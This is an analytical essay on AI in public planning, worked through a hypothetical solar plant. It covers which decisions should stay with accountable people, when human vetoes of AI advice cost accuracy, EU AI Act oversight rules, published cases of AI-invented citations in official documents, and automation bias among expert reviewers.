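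Mistakes about places quickly damaged their trust. Some answers treated Florida as a city, and one about Southeast Asia mentioned Panama City. The chatbot used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, so current systems probably make fewer such mistakes. The requests for sources and local context depend much less on the model.

The study is better evidence of what these experts want than of whether the answers suited the cities. Qayyum and colleagues recruited the six experts through their professional network for their knowledge of the field. The experts rated prepared answers and did not use the chatbot in a real decision. They rated whether an answer was accurate "to the best of my knowledge", which means little if the expert has never worked in that city. The researchers also intended to measure whether answers fitted the geographical and institutional context, but the three statements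 for this were mainly about whether the chatbot had understood the question. An outsider could have caught the mistakes about Florida and Panama City by checking a map, but would find it much harder to notice an outdated account of who collects bottles in Manila.

The reports included the views of local stakeholders, and one of the 13 questions asked what stakeholders in Manila had recommended. So the chatbot could draw on local knowledge once someone had asked people in Manila and written down their answers.

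### Knowing the field and knowing the place

A solar engineer from the capital is the right person to check whether the panels could produce 87,600 MWh a year, but may not be able to tell whether the site is empty. The engineer might sign off on a false statement that it is empty because the statement matches the register. Residents and front-line staff can also be wrong, or know only part of the answer.

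| Statement in the solar plan | Who could check it | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the site | Herders, neighbouring farmers | Whether goats could safely graze between the panels |
| Lorries can reach the site | District road engineer, local drivers | How much it would cost to strengthen the bridge |
| The permit takes 60 days | The inspector, recent applicants | Whether the law allows a faster procedure |
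| Owners will lease land for the power line | Owners and their tenants | Whether another route would work technically |
| The site does not flood | Older residents | The risk of a flood that comes once in a century |

Residents or front-line staff should check a plan when it depends on how people use a place now or how an office works in practice, and a mistake about either could change the site, cost or date. They do not need to check the net present value formula. They should check the plan before the province chooses the site, because afterwards the planning office will be tempted to treat existing uses of the land, such as grazing goats, as obstacles to a finished plan.

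It also matters which local people the province asks. *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a reply to Scott, describes Flavius Apion, a landlord under the Roman emperor Justinian. Apion's armed men beat tenants who displeased him. He also headed the emperor's bureaucracy, so an emperor who wanted to know about the countryside would have had to ask the man who was abusing the people there. In the province, the head of the village council may own land beside the site and expect to lease it for the power line. The council could truthfully report that the village supports the plant, while the families who graze goats on the site live in the hills and have no seat on the council.

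Most people will not read an 80-page plan, and they shouldn't have to. The planning office can pick out the few statements that depend on local knowledge and ask about each in plain language. It also needs to take care with the name of the site. Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) explains that official names help a stranger identify a place, while local names serve people who already know it. A herder may know "parcel 214" only as something like "the spring field". The herders are in the hills in August, so if the office starts asking then, somebody will have to drive up to find them.

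## Which judgements should stay with people even if AI is more accurate?

Somebody has to drive into the hills to ask the herders about the proposed power plant site because no AI system has their answers. If the families one day report their grazing routes by phone, nobody will need to make that trip. But the province would still have to decide whether it may take the pasture for the plant, because better grazing data won't settle that question.

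A province can have three kinds of reason for keeping a judgement with a person:

- Performance: AI does the job worse. For example, AI agents choose and justify discount rates less well than senior analysts do.
- Information: the AI system lacks facts that a person has or can get, such as the new weight limit on the bridge.
- Authority: someone must have the right to decide and must answer for the result, as when the treasury guarantees a loan.

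Some judgements stay with people because reviewers make them better than AI does, or because reviewers know facts the system lacks. The first reason lapses when tests show that AI does the job as well as the reviewer, and the second when the system gets reliable access to the missing facts. Authority is a reason that still applies when AI is more accurate, because greater accuracy doesn't give a system the right to spend public money.

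Writers often fail to separate these reasons. Deng and colleagues name four features of planning knowledge that they think AI cannot replicate: sensitivity to context, the balancing of conflicting values, constant adjustment to changing institutions, and democratic accountability. A better model with access to current regulations might handle context and institutional change quite well, but that would not make decisions more democratically accountable, because accountability depends on who takes part in a decision and who answers for it.

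### The argument from authority

The case for keeping some judgements with people permanently has four premises:

1. Facts alone do not settle some of the decisions in a plan.
2. People who must live with such a decision are entitled to a decision-maker who has a mandate, and whom they can question and hold to account.
3. An AI system has no mandate, and nobody can hold it to account.
4. Greater accuracy supplies neither a mandate nor accountability.

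If all four claims are true, these decisions should stay with people no matter how accurate AI becomes. The argument mostly holds, but it covers fewer decisions than its supporters tend to assume, and it doesn't require a person to approve every step.

### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that values already matter while experts are establishing the facts. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

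The same thing happens in the solar plan. Suppose that ordering the panels before the grid company signs the connection agreement would let the plant open about a month earlier, which is worth $0.5 million. If the company then refused, the province would lose $12 million. With a probability p that the company signs, ordering early pays on average only if

p × 0.5 > (1 − p) × 12, so p > 12/12.5 = 96%.

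Starting the detailed design early might bring the same gain while risking only $0.5 million, so any probability above 50% would justify it. Evidence that puts the probability at 85% would therefore justify paying the designers, but it is much too weak to justify ordering the panels.

In general, the threshold is L/(L + G), where L is the loss if the claim is false and G is the gain if it is true. An AI system can calculate this for any L and G. In the example both are sums of money, so there is little to dispute. But if L is a flooded village, somebody has to weigh that against a month's electricity sales, and no measurement can settle the comparison.

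One objection is that experts can avoid the problem by reporting only the probability and letting others decide what to do with it. Rudner replied that an expert who reports a probability of 85% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 85%, which also requires a decision about the evidence. This reply is not very convincing, because a forecaster can give 85% as an estimate without treating it as established. If every estimate did have to be accepted as a hypothesis, each acceptance would require another, without end.

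Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for people who advise policymakers. Part of the paper's argument is about the form in which advisers have to report their results. Suppose a hydrologist's models put the yearly chance of a flood at anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, and the one-page summary needs a single phrase, such as "low", "about 1%" or "up to 2%". "Low" could reassure people who ought to worry, while "up to 2%" could stop a plant that is probably safe. An LLM that condenses the study makes the same choice, and readers of the summary may never learn about it.

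Philosophers once hoped to confine values to the choice of what to study. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that they could not exclude values completely even from the way scientists justify their claims, so the first premise seems right. Still, a good report can keep the influence of values small by giving the whole range and stating the threshold separately. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements because otherwise they make them haphazardly.

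### Who loses, and how much risk is acceptable?

Planners often have to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. Yang and colleagues would give AI a large part in this. They expect reasoning agents to deliberate about competing values and challenge unfair patterns in past decisions, which a system that copies old allocations can't do. The agent looks for the plan with the highest weighted total of objectives such as equity and sustainability, but stakeholders set the weights. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, divides the work similarly. The machine ranks the cases and builds a queue, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". A person sets the weights, can veto the result and can ask for the reasons behind it.

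Even when everyone agrees on the facts, the best choice can depend on how much weight each group's gains and losses are given. Suppose building on the pasture would save the province $100,000 a year compared with another site, but would cost the 40 herding families a total of $20,000 a year. If every dollar counts equally, the pasture is the better site by $80,000 a year. If a dollar matters more than five times as much to a herder as to an average taxpayer, the other site is better.

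Economists have a standard way to choose such a weight. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and the average taxpayer earns five times as much as a herder, the weight is five and the sites tie. But this rule also depends on a judgement about how much inequality matters. The province could avoid the problem by using the pasture and paying the families $20,000 a year, if it actually pays and the families consider money a fair exchange.

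A model might predict the residents' preferred weight better than their elected assembly could. The assembly should want to see that prediction, and should explain itself if it votes differently. But the prediction isn't a decision by the residents, just as even a very accurate election forecast doesn't put anybody in office. Voters may also change their minds after hearing from the herders.

Risk raises the same difficulty. Suppose the plant's access road would change the drainage, so that 30 houses downstream had a 1% chance of flooding each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in the plant's 25-year life is

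1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%.

A larger drain costing $600,000 would lower the yearly chance to 0.1% and the 25-year chance to 2.5%. A hydrologist or an AI system can calculate these figures, but they don't determine whether the households should live with a 22% chance, or whether the province should spend the money on the drain or on a clinic.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, deals with a similar gap by requiring that a tolerated failure rate be set before testing begins. A legitimate public process has to set this rate, which developers can't derive from data or choose themselves. Industrial safety engineers similarly need to know the required level of safety before they design a system. In the solar plan, the province would have to set a limit on flood risk before it saw which limit its preferred site meets.

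### Binding other people and answering for harm

A 25-year sales contract binds customers who had no part in negotiating it, and a treasury guarantee binds future taxpayers who are still at school. People who accept such commitments do so partly because the law sets out who may make them and how. If an official signs without that legal power, the commitment is usually not binding, even if its terms are good.

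The law can also delegate decisions to machines. German administrative law already lets a machine issue a decision without human involvement if a statute allows it and the case leaves no room for discretion. A legislature could go further and let an AI system approve, for example, every rooftop solar panel that meets a published standard. So the third premise describes current institutions, which can change. Even then, people would have written the standard, and they could withdraw the system's authority and would have to answer for having granted it. The argument from authority therefore supports human control over who or what decides, but not a requirement that a person sign every permit.

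Answering for harm involves explaining what happened, putting it right, paying compensation and perhaps losing one's job. An AI system may be able to explain a failed project better than the minister can, but it has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose. A court could make the company that built the AI system pay, but people and organisations would still be the ones answering for the harm.

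Meaningful oversight requires more than a person's name on a form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for it: the system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and that behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An official who receives an 80-page plan at five o'clock and must sign it by six doesn't meet the second condition. If a plant approved under that plan later floods houses, the official can take the blame but could hardly have prevented the flooding.

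The second premise is that people are entitled to an accountable decision-maker, but in practice decision-makers can be hard to hold accountable. Ministers often leave office before a plant has finished its first year, and the people who negotiated a bad contract may have retired by the time customers notice. The premise also applies only where people disagree about the aim or about who should bear the burden. Hardly anyone thinks an elected official should set the switch that disconnects a damaged power line, because everybody agrees on what the switch is for and a more accurate setting is better.

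An adviser who is always right still doesn't have the minister's authority to decide, so the fourth premise holds. But authority over a decision doesn't entitle anyone to make up the facts behind it, so a minister who ignores an adviser with an excellent record needs a good explanation. The same should apply to a minister who ignores an AI system with an excellent record.

### Experts, elected officials and the people affected

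A judgement that has to stay with people need not stay with experts. Training in hydrology helps someone estimate that a group of houses has a 22% chance of flooding, but it doesn't make them better than a resident at judging whether that risk is acceptable. Experts may also differ from the public in how much risk they tolerate. For example, an engineer who has seen hundreds of minor floods may worry less about them than a family whose only house could flood.

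The level at which a risk limit is set can depend on who sets it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that societal decision-makers should set risk thresholds. It cites an older argument by Starr that autocracies and military organisations give the regime's welfare too much weight when they set such limits, while democratic governments also consider risk from the individual's point of view.

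Elected officials have the best general claim to make these choices, since voters can remove them. But a majority can vote to put the burden on a small group. The 40 families have no seat on the village council and few votes in the provincial assembly, so they need a hearing before the decision and rights that a majority vote alone can't cancel. Some choices belong to one person, such as a landowner who is free to refuse a lease.

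For the flood risk, the hydrologist could report the 22% estimate, the range around it and the cost of the larger drain. Residents could explain what a flood would do to them, and the assembly could then decide whether to pay for the drain or accept the risk. The assembly may not lower the estimate by vote, and the hydrologist shouldn't call the risk "low" just because the province needs electricity.

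Advisers can't keep values out of their reports entirely, so they should test whether those values change the recommendation. An AI system can help by rerunning the analysis with many different thresholds and weights. If the pasture is the best site under every weight that anyone involved would defend, the assembly has little to discuss. If the answer changes at a weight of five, the advisers should say so on the first page of the report.

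### When a human veto makes things worse

Keeping a person in charge can also do harm. Suppose an AI system recommends 100 projects, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. A reviewer stops six of the bad ones but also blocks 12 good ones, which reduces the number of correct decisions from 90 to 84. This outcome is plausible because, in experiments, people and AI together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

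The reviewer may still be worth having, because some mistakes cost more than others. If each bad project would lose $20 million and each blocked good one costs the province $5 million, the reviewer prevents losses of $120 million at a cost of $60 million. But suppose the AI improves until only one recommendation in 100 is bad, while the reviewer blocks the same proportions of good and bad projects as before. On average the reviewer then prevents losses of $12 million at a cost of $66 million, so the veto costs more than it saves.

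In a recent medical study, AI was much more accurate than the physicians who might be asked to check it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, which tested a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

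According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO first selects questions about the patient's history and identifies what matters in the physical examination. It then chooses tests, evaluates the results, orders more tests if necessary and updates its hypotheses along the way. A simulated panel of clinical experts carries out these steps together. The hard cases numbered more than 300.

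Patients with rare diseases would probably be worse off if a general physician could veto these diagnoses and mostly did so by trusting their own answer over the system's. The study doesn't measure this, because it compared physicians with the system and did not have them review the system's answers. Hospitals would also normally send such cases to specialists, who might have done better than generalists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

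Planning resembles this task in one important way, since a feasibility review is also a series of choices about what to find out next, such as whether to pay for drilling before or after asking about the land title. An AI system that chooses medical tests well might learn to choose surveys well, and a reviewer should take that possibility seriously.

Diagnosis differs from the province's energy planning mostly in having an answer that can be checked. Each published case has a known diagnosis, so researchers can mark the system right or wrong the same day. The solar plant will run for 25 years, and even then nobody will know how the province would have done with a battery at the hospital instead. A planning office will also have far fewer comparable cases to learn from. In the simulation, the system could request information from the case file, but the province's files contain nothing about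 the goats. A doctor and patient normally both want the right diagnosis, while the energy office and the herders disagree about what the plan is for.

Diagnosis is also only part of medicine. If MAI-DxO correctly finds a tumour, the patient still decides whether to have a risky operation. Very few people would say the patient's refusal makes the system less accurate.

A planning office can treat vetoes in the same way. An official who rejects the flood estimate because "the river has never come up that far" is disputing a fact and should have to produce evidence, particularly if the system's past estimates have been good. An assembly that accepts the estimate but rejects the site for the herders' sake hasn't made a mistake of this kind. Officials may try to pass off a favour to a friend as a value judgement, which is a good reason to make them state their grounds in public.

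### What the law and professional rules require

The consolidated text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. The Article doesn't require a person to make every decision, but for certain biometric identifications, at least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

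The delay to these rules comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, which the National Law Review describes as the first substantive amendment to the Act. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these start dates:

| High-risk systems | Start date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
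| AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already in use before the rules start | 2 August 2030 |

An LLM that drafts a plan for a solar plant would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, even in the EU. In electricity supply, the Act's high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component. Draft guidelines on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page include a system that detects grid anomalies to support decisions about shutdowns, but exclude tools that forecast demand or recommend ways to manage it. None of their examples is a tool for drafting plans. The same LLM would be high-risk if the province used it to decide which poor households get help with their electricity bills, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential assistance, as *AllotNet* notes.

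Engineers face a stricter duty. US state laws generally allow a licensed engineer to put a professional seal on a design only if the engineer had "responsible charge" of the work, meaning direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design is not enough. An engineer who receives a complete AI-generated layout for the substation therefore can't seal it after only reading it carefully, however accurate the tool is. The engineer would have to set the requirements, direct the work and make the engineering decisions. It is less clear how closely an engineer must direct an AI tool for this to count as supervision.

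The CRAFT principles are not legally binding, but they are the only one of these three sets of rules written for policymaking with LLMs. Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for each decision, including which sources the office used, how it interpreted them, and the final wording. That person cannot pass the responsibility to the model. They add that accountability is possible only if people already control how the office uses the model and have checked its output. Adding a junior planner's name to the finished document would therefore not satisfy the principle.

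### Six decisions about the solar plant

The three reasons apply to the province's decisions in different combinations.

| Decision | Reason to keep it with a person now | What would end that reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much electricity will the plant produce? | Performance, if software still forecasts worse than an engineer | Several years of forecasts that match real output |
| What return would investors require? | Performance and information: AI justifies its rates poorly, and no lender has made an offer | Better-justified rates and written offers |
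| Who uses the site now? | Information | Reliable reports that the families have confirmed |
| Is the design safe to build? | Performance and authority: an engineer answers for the seal | Better AI for the calculations, but only a change in the law for the seal |
| How much flood risk should the 30 houses bear? | Authority | Nothing that AI can do by itself |
| Should the treasury guarantee the loan? | Authority | Only a law that delegates the decision, for which lawmakers would answer |

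Some of these decisions include a second decision that better information can't settle. Once the province knows that 40 families use the site, it no longer needs a person to fill that gap in the information, but somebody with authority must still decide whether the families have to leave. Similarly, the return that investors require is a fact about the market, but the rate at which the province discounts future public benefits is partly a judgement about how much later residents should count. An AI system therefore shouldn't use the investors' rate to discount public benefits without saying so.

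Forecasting output is the easiest judgement to hand over. If the software's forecasts have been more accurate than the engineer's for several years, the engineer should no longer be able to overrule them without new measurements, and could spend the time at the substation instead.

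## What happened when unchecked AI text entered official documents?

An official can have the authority to approve a document and still not check it. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found invented sources in documents that governments had already published: a national policy, two consultants' reports and two US grant notices. In the US Congress, lawyers said that AI-drafted bills took longer to correct than to write.

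### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies began work on a national AI policy in 2024. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026 and at a special sitting on 1 April. The department published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April and gave the public two months to comment. The draft proposed several new institutions, including an AI ethics board and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. It also called for human oversight of critical AI decisions.

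Two weeks later, News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. One reference named an "AI Policy Journal", but the reporters found no evidence that it exists. Others named real journals, so the reporters wrote to the editors. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* replied that the journal had never published the article, or anything by an author with that surname. According to Techdirt, the researcher Damien Charlotin also flagged at least four of the draft's references, using software built to find invented citations.

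The department first told News24 that these "technical referencing matters" did not affect the substance of the policy. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue". In the statement, quoted by IOL (2026), he said "the most plausible explanation" was that the draft included AI-generated citations without proper verification. He was inferring the use of AI from the result. He also promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1467* (2026), the communications and home affairs departments have since suspended a total of four officials. The entry also mentions a Home Affairs white paper with similar references.

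The draft policy was not formally withdrawn until 12 June, two days after the public comment period had ended (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). The department appointed a panel of seven experts (Ndzendze, *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, 2026). The new draft should reach the Cabinet by March 2027, and public comment will follow only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). In late November, the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026).

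According to The Next Web, the original draft passed through civil servants, consultations with specialists, a review by the minister, and the Cabinet. Malatsi's explanation in September became the headline of Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026). The same week, Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, quoted Malatsi as saying that the minister's side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft. Both statements can be true, because a minister's office can argue for weeks about whether the country needs an AI ethics board without checking any of the references.

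### Two reports by Deloitte

The consulting firm Deloitte had similar trouble in two countries in 2025 (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

Deloitte wrote a 237-page report for the Australian government on enforcing welfare rules, for $290,000. After it was published in July, a researcher noticed references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. In a revised version later posted on the government's website, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a commercial LLM service. The firm had to refund part of the fee.

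The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte Canada just under $1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. The province released the plan in May. In November the *Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that it cited made-up papers and named real researchers as authors of work they had never done. One of them, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of the six other people named as co-authors. Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the plan, only "selectively" to support a small number of citations.

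In both cases, Deloitte said that correcting the references did not change the findings. This can be true if other evidence supports the claims. It is harder to accept for the Canadian report, which, according to the *Independent*, used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Those conclusions need another source, and a corrected footnote doesn't show whether Deloitte had one from the start or looked for it afterwards.

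The same problem could arise with the solar plan. If the study behind the operating costs of $0.8 million a year turned out not to exist, the figure might still be about right, but the reviewer would have to treat it as an assumption until somebody found evidence for it.

### AI-drafted bills in the US House

The Office of the Legislative Counsel employs lawyers who turn proposals from members of the US House of Representatives into legal text. In August 2026, Politico reported that error-ridden AI drafts were swamping the office, according to *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026). The evidence is what current and former congressional officials told the press, not a count of such drafts.

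*AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff members in the US Congress use Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills, and that lawyers say fixing one of these drafts takes longer than writing a bill themselves. Outside groups also send in AI-written proposals. The usual faults are wrong citations of existing law, confused legal definitions and poor wording, according to a summary by Chinese state television (央视新闻, *AI写的立法提案涌入美国国会 错误百出*, 2026).

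Such drafts are probably slow to fix because the lawyer has to work out what the member wanted. If a bill defines "operator" differently in sections 2 and 9, somebody has to ask the member which definition is right, because the answer won't be in a law book.

The lawyers' experience may make AI drafts look worse than they are on average. The lawyers probably recognise an AI draft mainly by its mistakes, and may mistake a good one for a careful staff member's work. On the other hand, people who correct drafts can only describe the errors they noticed.

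### Citations in US grant notices

On 23 June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Applicants would have to teach "body literacy", which the notices define as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Evidence that this approach works mattered because, by law, three quarters of the programme's grant money is for repeating approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective.

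Two counties and two non-profit organisations went to court. One of their attorneys, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven articles the notices cited and reported that five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that the real articles did not support the department's claims either. One of them, a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, was apparently used as evidence about how adolescents make decisions.

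In the *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) he issued on 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the studies "appear" either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The court inferred from the type of error that AI was used. It did not establish this, and did not need to, because the legal question was whether the department had acted reasonably and explained its reasons. A careless person could have named the wrong journals for three articles. Carelessness is a less plausible explanation for citing two articles that don't exist, but a person could have invented those without an LLM.

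The ruling is also preliminary, and HHS had not rebutted the evidence, arguing that it could not discuss it fully at such short notice. Crosscheck therefore overstates the ruling when it says a judge "found" that the policy rested on non-existent citations. The citations were only a small part of the case. Cooper thought it likely that the new requirements were too vague, contradicted the evidence, and departed from earlier policy without explanation. Cooper's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stops HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling, but the court declined for now to restore the grants HHS had cancelled.

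Correcting the references would not have fixed the notices. HHS itself wrote in one notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, and the court's early record contained no existing programme that centred on body literacy and met the other new conditions. A reviewer who knew the law could have asked which proven programme the applicants were supposed to repeat.

### Did any approver have to open the sources?

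| Document | Approvals before publication | Who had the task of opening the sources | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Department, minister, Cabinet | Apparently the department's quality assurance, which did not do it | Journalists and a researcher, within about two weeks |
| Deloitte's Australian report | Deloitte and the government that published it | Unclear | A researcher, within about three months |
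| Deloitte's Canadian report | Deloitte and the provincial government | Unclear | Journalists, after about six months |
| House bills | None yet, as these were drafts | Lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel | The same lawyers, during drafting |
| US grant notices | HHS | Unclear | An opposing attorney, within two months |

The House is the only case where it is clear that someone was responsible for checking the text against the law and did so. The errors there took up the lawyers' time, but the ones they caught never reached a published bill. In South Africa, several levels of approval added no protection against invented references, because people at each level could assume that someone at an earlier one had checked for them. Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte in eight instalments, so officials had several chances to look at the work, although the payments may simply have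 been due on set dates.

A small check would probably have been enough. Suppose that exactly six of the 67 South African references were fictitious. An approver who opened 20 of them at random would have had an 89% chance of hitting at least one of the six. Opening just ten would have given a 64% chance. At five minutes each, all 67 would have taken less than six hours. For the US grant notices, opening two of the seven articles would have exposed at least one bad citation with a probability of 95%:

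1 − (2/7 × 1/6) = 0.95.

These figures apply to an approver who searches for each reference and treats a missing article as a warning. A busy approver who trusts the drafter may not do this.

### Which errors become scandals?

Anyone with an internet connection can find out that a cited article doesn't exist. This requires no engineering knowledge, site access or government permission, and software like Charlotin's can do much of the searching. The result is also easy to report, because the journal's editor can confirm it in one sentence.

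Most of the errors that would ruin the solar plan, by contrast, would come to light only later. If the connection to the substation costs $8 million more than the plan assumes, the province may not learn this until the grid company sends its quotation. If the access road floods, the province will find out in the first wet spring. If the utility doesn't pay reliably, the plant may have been running for three years before anyone notices, and few people will connect the missing money with a paragraph that an LLM wrote in 2026.

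Counting scandals can therefore mislead people about which errors are common. Suppose a set of AI-generated plans contains 10 invented references and 30 serious cost mistakes. If outsiders discover 80% of the invented references within a year but only 5% of the cost mistakes, the public will hear of eight invented references and, on average, 1.5 cost mistakes. Invented references will seem more than five times as common as cost mistakes, when they are actually a third as common.

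Malatsi withdrew the South African draft because six articles in its bibliography could not be found, but the draft also had weaknesses that a perfect bibliography would not have fixed. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) asks who would pay for the compensation fund, how the new institutions would enforce their rules, and where the necessary computing facilities and electricity would come from. These questions about finance and feasibility matter more to whether the policy could work than the missing articles do.

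The cases also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many official documents contain AI-generated text. Five known failures among 50 such documents would be alarming, but if there were 50,000, we would still know little about the rest, most of which nobody has checked. The known cases are not a random sample either. News24 was examining a national policy open for public comment, and Talmor was trying to win a lawsuit, so both had strong reasons to check the references. A plan for one power plant in a remote province may never have such a reader.

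An invented reference is good evidence that nobody opened that source before approving the text, and a reason to doubt that anyone checked the parts that are harder to verify. It doesn't prove that the sentence citing it is false. The cases also don't show that AI makes more mistakes than people do, since nobody compared these documents with similar ones that people had written alone.

These scandals may become rarer as more systems use RAG, but plans could then look safer than they are, since a claim can be wrong even when its reference is real. To estimate how often AI-generated plans fail, researchers would have to check a random sample, including plans that never made the news, and examine the costs, sites and legal claims as thoroughly as the footnotes.

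## Why do expert reviewers miss errors in AI output?

Apparently nobody tried to look up the invented references in South Africa's draft policy before publication. But experts who know the subject well also miss errors in AI drafts they have read.

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained an error. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to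 Medical Economics.

Qualified reviewers can miss errors even in a short text, as the physicians did in this experiment. The experiment doesn't show how many errors they would have missed in a colleague's drafts.

### Automation bias and attention

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before LLMs existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and linked two effects. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, which occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't report. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone doesn't cure complacency. Automation bias also occurs in teams, and training or instructions don't prevent it.

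Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed to report a fault. Participants noticed 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the faults, so the faults were visible, and the others missed them because they had stopped looking.

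The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways people come to follow a machine's bad advice. They may overlook signs of an error, or they may believe the machine's judgement is better than their own. If the solar plan wrongly says that the substation has room for 50 MW, one engineer might never open the drawing that shows the smaller transformer. Another might see the drawing but assume that the AI system had newer information. More review time could help the first engineer but would do little for the second.

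### When errors are rare

People are also more likely to miss things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

A reviewer who has just checked 60 references without finding an error will probably check the next one less carefully. Reading a plan is a different task, but if the same rates applied to a plan with 300 statements, a reviewer would catch about 25 of 30 errors and miss five. If a better AI system made only three errors, the reviewer would catch two and miss about one. The second plan would be safer, but almost all of the improvement would come from the AI. The reviewer would still have to read 300 statements to find two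 errors, and the office may start to question whether the review is worth paying for.

### The first figure on the page

A reviewer who reads a figure before making an estimate tends to stay close to that figure, an effect called anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Northcraft and Neale, 1987), estate agents inspected a real house and received the same information about it, except for the asking price, which varied. The agents' valuations rose with the asking price, although few of them mentioned considering it.

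An AI-generated plan supplies a starting figure for almost every question. An economist working alone might choose a discount rate of 8.5% for a solar plant, which gives a net present value of −$4.4 million. If the draft uses 6%, the same economist might object that this is too low and settle on 7%, which gives +$1.9 million. The review would look critical and move the rate in the right direction, but the plant would now appear worth building.

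### Fluent explanations

Older warning systems mostly produced a light, a sound or a number. LLM advice comes with a fluent explanation, which makes the advice more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes. The explanation is useful if it helps the reader check the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

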